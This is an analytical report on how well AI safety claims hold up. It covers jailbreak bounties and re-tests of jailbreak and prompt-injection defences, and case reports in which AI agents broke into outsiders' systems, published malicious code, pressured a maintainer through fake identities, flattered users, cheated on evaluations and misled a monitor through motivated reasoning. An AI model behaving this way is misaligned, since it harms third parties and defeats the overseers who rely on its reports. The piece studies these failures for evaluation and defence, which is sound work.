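A robust safeguard must withstand people who study it and invent new ways around it, so the best check on a robustness claim is a second attempt by later or stronger attackers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have one of the fullest records of such attempts, because the company published its robustness claim and then the attacks that succeeded.

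### Anthropic's bounty and its public challenge

Constitutional Classifiers screen a user's messages and the model's replies for help with dangerous weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a two-month bug bounty on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions. Anthropic's announcement of 3 February, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), therefore called the prototype "robust to thousands of hours of human red teaming" for universal jailbreaks.

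The prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic had since built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and had tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. With the new classifiers, 4.4% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without them. On the day of the announcement, the company invited the public to spend a week attacking a model guarded, apparently, by the newer classifiers.

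| | Bug bounty | Public challenge, 3–10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | over 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on four types of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| People who got answers to every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline |

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. A second participant's jailbreak was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions, and the other two participants' jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

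### Was the first result wrong?

The February claim still holds as worded, since nobody found a universal jailbreak of the prototype during the bounty. The challenge tested a different system, which had to let far more ordinary requests through. Effort does not explain the different outcomes, because the challenge took about as many hours as the bounty, which Sharma and colleagues estimate at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

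Chance could explain the difference even if the two systems were equally strong. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours of testing would find none 44% of the time, and 4,720 hours would find none 28% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 to 4,720 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,000 to 1,600 hours. At that rate, the challenge would have produced two to four jailbreaks. The bounty result was therefore too weak to support a forecast that the public would fail.

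These calculations treat each hour as an independent trial, which makes the safeguard look stronger than it is, because participants learn as they go. All four successes came at the end of the week. A claim written on the fifth day could have cited hundreds of participants and no complete success, but the first complete success came the next day.

Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could learn only by trying out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas normally it could have watched for suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. Both points are fair, but they matter more for a claim about real-world harm than for a claim about whether a universal jailbreak exists.

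The result also depended on the definition of failure. The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. Nine of the bounty reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, though Sharma and colleagues think many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggest. They also rejected one apparent universal jailbreak because it relied on a fault in how they had deployed the classifier, not in the classifier itself. Rejecting it was right for a claim about the classifier, but a backtest of the whole system would have to count it as a failure.

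### Later versions of the same safeguard

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported Anthropic's further bounties on four successive designs. The paper counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

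| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The newest version has the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but testers also attacked it the least. If it were as weak as the earlier generation, 198,000 attempts would still turn up no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. The two-stage version's clean record is stronger evidence, because it would have only a 4% probability on the same assumption. Yet Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had correctly shown that the version was hard for bounty hunters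 to beat, but it gave Anthropic little evidence about stronger attackers.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's June 2026 claim that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours. At the rate seen in the 2025 challenge, 1,000 hours would pass without a universal jailbreak about 76% of the time. So the figure alone could not show that Fable 5 was better protected than the system people had beaten 16 months earlier, although attackers had also had that time to improve.

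### Twelve published defences

Constitutional Classifiers held up far better than most defences that outsiders have re-tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences published by other researchers and companies. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user's interests. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

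One defence, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks, but the re-test reached 96%. When Nasr and colleagues tested two other defences, as little as 1% of the standard attacks succeeded, compared with over 95% of the attacks designed against those defences. Even against PIGuard, the most resistant filter, the new attacks succeeded 71% of the time. The low figures were accurate for the standard attacks, but they did not predict how the defences would perform against attacks designed with them in mind.

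This result may not generalise to other defences. Nasr and colleagues picked twelve well-known defences that covered a wide range of techniques, and well-known defences may be more or less robust than obscure ones. Even if the sample had been random, twelve failures out of twelve would be compatible with up to 22% of all such defences withstanding attack. Most of the twelve were also single measures, while large developers usually combine several.

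The testers were also unusually strong. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who used large amounts of computing power and chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. In some tests, the attacking program had access to the filter's confidence scores. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On the scenarios where they compared automated search with the human participants, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

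A defender could reasonably reply that few criminals have such resources. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know only whether each defence could be broken, and did not try to measure how much effort that took. Their result is therefore good evidence that these defences do not stop a determined expert, but weak evidence about how long they would delay an amateur.

### A jailbreak that was already public

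Attackers can sometimes reuse an old jailbreak on a newer model. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. They then tried a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked without any changes on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort.

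As a forecast, the perfect refusal rate was as wrong as possible. The attack was public before V4-Pro existed, so testers could have found the weakness by trying the jailbreaks that had worked on the previous model. Developers could do this before every release with very little effort. The results would also serve as a baseline for other evaluations, since an evaluation that misses what the old jailbreaks reveal adds nothing.

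Jailbreaks have longer-lasting consequences for a downloadable model like DeepSeek's. A company that runs its own model can block a jailbreak after learning of it, but DeepSeek cannot fix the copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Measuring the effort until the first success

An attack success rate can serve as a forecast only if it comes with a stated amount of attacker effort. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 300 independent attempts still has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The 99% figure also applies only to the attacks tested, and an attacker can use different ones.

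A more useful claim would give the time until the first successful jailbreak and the attacker's skill and access. For example, a developer might state that a specialist with an ordinary account and no inside knowledge of the safeguards has a 30% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons within 40 hours. A backtester could hire several such specialists and score the 30% like any other probability.

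Estimates of how long it takes to break a safeguard should include testers who give up. If three testers succeed after 10, 30 and 60 hours, and two stop after 100 hours each without success, the successful times average 33 hours. But the five testers together spent 300 hours on three successes, or 100 hours per success, which is the better estimate if success is equally likely in every hour. Leaving out the two who stopped would understate the time needed to break the safeguard by a factor of three.

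Anthropic reported that only one participant found a high-risk jailbreak in its newest classifiers. That person needed 30 hours, while all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The 30 hours is closer to what a talented individual might need, but the total is more relevant to how often a crowd of mixed ability will succeed.

Skill can matter more than time in finding jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested combinations made at random and by experts. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, a lower bar than Anthropic's. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of the 500 made by experts. Against Google's Gemini 3.1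 Pro, 18 of the random combinations and 231 of the expert ones were universal. An expert's combination was thus about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini.

How often an attack succeeds also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences, including MELON. An attack that took no account of how MELON worked succeeded 76% of the time, and an attacker with full knowledge of its design succeeded 95% of the time. If a claim of resistance doesn't state what the testers knew, readers can't tell which kind of attack it covers.

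Timm and colleagues also report the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a statistical lower limit of more than $14,000 for these models. This evidence, gathered about two weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, independently supports the company's June claim about the model.

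This support is limited, however. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which are the kind that beat most of the twelve defences. Their method also found no universal jailbreak of the older GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had developed one for cyberattacks in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, which may account for the different results. AISI could not check whether the updates worked because of a configuration problem in the version it received.

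Testing effort reported as computing time is hard to compare with human effort. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics processor time, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That is about 80 years on one A100, but chip-hours can't be converted into hours of skilled human work, and more of the same search may keep missing what a person would try first.

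### How the time has changed

AISI has measured how long experts take to jailbreak several developers' systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Testers needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer a range of questions on biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

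This comparison is based on only one success on each of two systems. If both systems had the same constant chance of being broken in any hour, the second would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. So the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. AISI offers the pair as an example of progress and adds that there has been much less progress on other systems and other types of misuse.

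The subject tested makes nearly as much difference as those six months. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that reported only the first figure would be accurate, but only about its best-defended area. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in biology, where experts had found ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, they found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

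AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested when it published the trends report. Given that record, a forecaster should start with a very low probability that a new model has no universal jailbreak, though a claim that an expert will need more than a day to find one may be quite plausible. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable successor will be harder to jailbreak.

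### Whether older attacks predict newer ones

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector trained on older jailbreaks would still catch newer ones, as it might if attackers mostly reuse old ideas. They gathered 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, trained the detector on the first month, and ran it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

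The early figure was therefore about 27 times too optimistic, though the old detector still caught more than 94% of the newer attacks. Retraining the detector every week on its own past verdicts, with no new human labels, largely solved the problem. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, its miss rate over the period fell from 4% to 0.3%. The retrained detector could still miss entirely new types of attack. A separate method caught some of these by checking whether a suspicious prompt also unlocked other harmful requests.

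Piet and colleagues state that these results apply to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to defeat it. They also reconstructed part of the timeline, using votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate how popular each jailbreak was on a given day. The ordinary spread of new jailbreaks raised the miss rate by a few percentage points in nine months, whereas among the twelve defences, attackers who targeted a particular defence raised it from almost nothing to over 90%. A developer can probably forecast the first kind of increase from past data, but the second depends on whether a capable attacker decides to target the defence.

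Benchmarks become outdated for a similar reason, since developers can train against published prompts. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) proposed a benchmark that researchers can easily regenerate. They ran existing attack programs on four small open models and kept the prompts that worked on the most models. On models not used to select them, these prompts had an average success rate of up to 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the same pool and 18.4% for HarmBench, a widely used fixed benchmark.

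So a prompt's success on a few old models helps predict its success on newer and larger ones. Testing with such prompts is useful to a developer about to release a model, and would probably have exposed a weakness like the one in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But the experiment used the same attack methods on the old and new models, so it did not test whether a good score predicts resistance to methods invented later. The prompts that broke the most models also distinguished only 71% of pairs of models with statistical confidence, while a selection that balanced the types of request distinguished 84%.

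MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, keeps its benchmark's attacks secret to make them harder to train against. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% with known jailbreaks. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they refused anything written in the style of a jailbreak, regardless of its content. Such a model could score well until attackers changed their style.

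The consortium is preparing version 1.1 with a wider range of attacks, which makes a proper backtest possible. Maple and colleagues could run the new attacks on the same eight models, with the same grading, and check whether the models that resisted the old attacks also resist the new ones better than the other models do.

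## Case reports of misbehaviour and misuse that evaluations missed

Jailbreak contests record how many people attacked a safeguard and for how long. For other kinds of failure, much of the evidence comes from case reports, in which a developer or evaluator describes something that has already gone wrong. A detailed report can show why earlier tests gave no warning. There are four main causes, and one case can have several of them:

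- **Never tested:** nobody ran a test that could have revealed the behaviour.
- **Tested and not seen:** a suitable test existed, but the behaviour did not appear in it or the testers overlooked it.
- **Seen and discounted:** testers noticed a warning sign, and the developer went ahead anyway.
- **Outside the stated conditions:** the failure happened in circumstances that the claim did not cover.

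The cause matters for the remedy. For example, writing another test does little for a developer that already had a warning and overrode it.

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. On 2 May, OpenAI published a review explaining what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

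The model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks OpenAI used to approve releases tested for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and believed that this had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. Users' preference for agreeable answers could therefore distort both the training and the trial.

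Discovery took about two days. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Flattery shows up in ordinary chats, so very many users could notice it quickly.

We can't judge how much weight the testers' unease deserved at the time, however decisive it looks in hindsight, without knowing how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose 5% of updates go badly wrong, and testers express unease about half of all updates, including all the bad ones. An update that made testers uneasy would then have a 10% chance of going badly wrong, compared with 5% for updates overall.

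### Extortion and espionage with Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In November, it disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work in that campaign.

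The most relevant earlier claim is in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. After testing the models on hacking exercises, Anthropic judged that they did not show catastrophically risky cybersecurity abilities. Neither campaign clearly contradicts this, because the claim covered only catastrophic risk, and stealing data from 17 organisations is serious but not a catastrophe in the sense Anthropic's safety policy uses. But the card gave readers little help in judging whether criminals would soon use Claude for real break-ins.

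Anthropic had also tested whether the models would refuse to write malicious code. The spies got around such refusals by telling Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A model's refusal of openly malicious requests is weak evidence that it will refuse disguised ones. The refusal tests are closer to a case where evaluators tested for the problem but did not see it.

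The capability tests may have been partly accurate. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings during the espionage campaign and sometimes invented login details, which hindered a fully automated attack.

Anthropic detected the espionage in mid-September and disclosed it on 13 November. Its accounts are mainly about the product, Claude Code, so matching the misuse to a specific model's system card takes some guesswork.

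### Claude Mythos 5 in a government test

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, reproduced in *claude fable 5*, Anthropic rated the model roughly as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly less aligned than Claude Mythos Preview, and better aligned than other developers' models and all other earlier Claude models. It also warned that Mythos 5 still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals".

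In July, the UK's AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

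| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as was common in such tests. It had not told the models to avoid deceiving people or to leave outside systems alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had the information it needed to solve the task properly.

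These conditions put the incident outside the scope of any claim about Anthropic's public products. AISI stressed that the configurations it tested were not commercially available, although iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5 normally ships only to invited customers and without the classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5. The conditions are a weaker defence of the claim about alignment, which concerns what a model tries to do, because classifiers only limit what it can succeed in doing. Internet access gave Mythos 5 an opportunity to attack outsiders but was not an instruction to do so.

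The misbehaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July after general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI was not monitoring the agents as they worked, so it might have taken much longer to discover less obvious misbehaviour. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has since searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, as iTnews reports.

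Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. The 95% interval is roughly 10% to 36% assuming independent runs, but the runs were not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. UK AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. The 21% figure applies at most to similar exercises under similar conditions.

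### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had left a connection open by mistake. In AISI's test, by contrast, internet access was deliberate.

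Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while gathering material for METR to review, and discovered a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

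The fourth incident involved an early, unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented it from stopping. It later broke into a third party's machine, changed its settings and read someone's personal information. This happened in one of Anthropic's own tests, but the record went unread for months.

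The other three incidents differed in how the models reasoned:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An unreleased research model decided that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised that it had reached a real system, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran that moment.
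- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a live database.

In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It withdrew that explanation, itself a claim about safety, six weeks later on 9 September. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic now thinks it should not have relied only on what a model wrote to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

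Tests before the model's release had not warned of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no intended solution within the rules, so to that extent it had not tested the cause.

Anthropic had also seen and discounted a smaller warning. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for giving up on an impossible task. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers the choice a mistake and says that leaving out the exercises probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

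The test was too imprecise, or aimed at the wrong situations, to detect a difference that mattered. This does not show that Anthropic should have blocked the release on the results it had, because a drop within normal variation usually means nothing.

### Why the tests and the conduct differed

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July test on 23 October. Anthropic had already studied its own incidents in September. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 could often recognise that an action was harmful and still carry it out, which is a problem for any evaluation that relies on asking the model whether an action is harmful.

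AISI's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the point just before it submitted the malicious code. This time a second AI model simulated the internet, so that nobody could be harmed. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

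With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, so it would have scored well on an ethics questionnaire. But when it continued the task instead of answering questions, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

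Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap in six of the seven models they compared, though its size depended on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three.

Anthropic found something similar when it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions in the code-library incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only about 1% of the time. Strengthening the evidence that the system was real changed what the model wrote but had little effect on what it did.

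Mythos 5 did respond to some evidence. When Anthropic added a line clearly stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminders about the limits of the task worked best when they were recent. The model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which may help explain why shorter tests missed the problem.

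For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than whether the target was real. It acted against the real company in 69% of unmodified reruns and 67% of reruns that added evidence that the company was real. The figure fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade it. So a test that varies only how real the target looks could miss what drives a model's behaviour.

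Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that developers use to catch misbehaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors reviews a model's reasoning and actions after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the code-library incident because it accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the task to continue. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they tested. The researchers suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check. Both organisations also relied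 heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that affects the models' actions.

### Whether newer models are safer

AISI and Anthropic each built simulations to find out how common this kind of misbehaviour is. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity. The table shows the four models that appear in both sets of results.

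| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Both simulations contradict the June assessment that Mythos 5 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.8, at least for this kind of task. AISI may have overestimated the gap, since Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Mythos 5 because both organisations designed their scenarios after seeing it fail. The original July runs do not have that problem. In those, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, and the other six models together misbehaved in 1 of 79.

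The two sets of results for the newer models differ by a factor of about 30 for Opus 5 and 110 for Mythos 5.1, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and its automated tester tried to provoke them. Anthropic warns against relying on its absolute rates, and neither set of figures can be used to forecast how often these models will attack outsiders in real use.

There is also disagreement about why the newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) attributes the dispute to two possible explanations, improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic had suggested in its September analysis that better training environments were responsible, citing its finding that a version of Mythos 5 trained with more boundary exercises showed less biased reasoning. AISI's researchers could not tell whether the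 newer Claude models were better aligned or better at recognising tests, because these models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did.

The two explanations imply different behaviour in real use. If training is responsible, the improvement should last when models have no cues that they are being tested. Harmless-looking tasks with real tools, tight containment and no obvious sign of an evaluation would test this better than another simulation.

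### METR's review of a claim about AI research

Anthropic's August risk report also led to a dispute about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because Anthropic's policy imposes further obligations once the acceleration reaches a set threshold, which the company had updated since its previous risk report.

In November 2026, METR concluded in a review that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR had also studied internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

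On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic moved towards METR's conclusion about the threshold without conceding that the August figures were wrong.

If Anthropic already had the evidence in August, the miss happened because Anthropic saw the evidence and discounted it. Outsiders cannot tell whether it had the evidence by then, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Some of the acceleration may also have happened after August, and a backtest should score the August statement only against what was true in August.

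METR had much less access when it reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. A reviewer who sees only the report can find weak arguments in it, but has little chance of discovering important facts that the developer left out.

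### Correct warnings

Several people and organisations had warned of problems like those in July. In its April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour had appeared only during monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review, according to the think tank Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic was also concerned about long tasks with network access, which were hard to test in so short a time. The July misbehaviour occurred in tasks of this type.

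An earlier real-world case also resembled the attack on the open-source maintainer. After a maintainer of the matplotlib software library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic (2026) cites this as a warning sign in its research on misaligned agents. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, according to the list of posts on its *Updates on AISI's work*.

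These warnings identified the right area, but none gave a probability or specified what would happen. Cheating on a test is also much less serious than attacking a stranger. UK AISI's own alignment tests that spring examined whether Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. A model could pass those tests and still attack third parties to complete a task.

Warnings can also change after publication. Three days after Anthropic released its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, it clarified that some passages covered only risks from similar kinds of misalignment, not all future alignment risks. It also corrected its account of how it had tested its monitoring to say that it had attacked one key component, not the full system. A backtester who used only the corrected version would score narrower claims than those first published.

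### False alarms

False alarms are harder to find, because few people write reports about harm that did not occur. One candidate is GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI withheld the largest version in February 2019 because it feared malicious use, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. This case is debatable, because OpenAI had released smaller versions first and the delay gave other people time to prepare.

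Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 describes a less well-known case. The company had doubts about the boundary exercises, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. It no longer thinks the exercises were particularly responsible for the laziness, so a mistaken concern about usefulness contributed to a safety failure.

Automated warnings need the same scrutiny. After the incidents, Anthropic reported that the classifiers protecting Fable 5 would have blocked all three cases it had studied in depth. But the classifiers reacted to the opening instructions, probably because these described a hacking exercise. They would presumably have blocked many legitimate exercises too, and Anthropic does not use them in such tests because they flag so much.

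The search of 481 million transcripts shows how many false leads a wide search can produce. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and its second stage found only the four incidents already known, which comprised seven runs. The first stage therefore flagged over a million transcripts for each run involved in an incident. This is acceptable in a search after the event, because computers read the transcripts, but no human team could respond to that many alarms during live monitoring.

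Some warnings have not yet been confirmed or refuted. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Across 100 scenarios, Astra tried to deliver malicious code 32% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of its runs, Astra's output stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may behave differently when the results appear genuine to it. A backtester could preregister the warning now, before the outcome is known.

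### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

A failure rate requires a count of the claims that held and of those that failed without anyone noticing, and case reports supply neither.

The rate of misbehaviour is just as uncertain, because it depends on which runs one counts. Claude models attacked outsiders in seven runs across Anthropic's four incidents. The company searched 481 million transcripts in all, so the rate is about 1.5 per 100 million. The first search found six of those runs among 141,000 transcripts, or about 4 per 100,000. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs.

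These figures differ so much mainly because they cover situations with different opportunities to misbehave. Most of the 481 million transcripts involved no hacking exercise and no route to the internet. The most useful figure would be how often a model attacked outsiders during long, difficult tasks with real internet access, but nobody has published the number of such tasks.

The cases also cannot show which developer's claims are most reliable. Most of them involve Claude, partly because Anthropic searched its records and published what it found. Järviniemi and colleagues also refer to recent incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

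The cases also don't show which of the four causes is most common. Outsiders can sometimes see that a test was missing from a system card, but they usually learn that a developer discounted a warning only if the developer admits it, as OpenAI did over GPT-4o and Anthropic did over Mythos 5. Developers could make this easier to study by recording testers' concerns before each release, including releases that later go well. A backtester could then compare how often problems followed releases with and without such concerns.

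## What fields with longer records found

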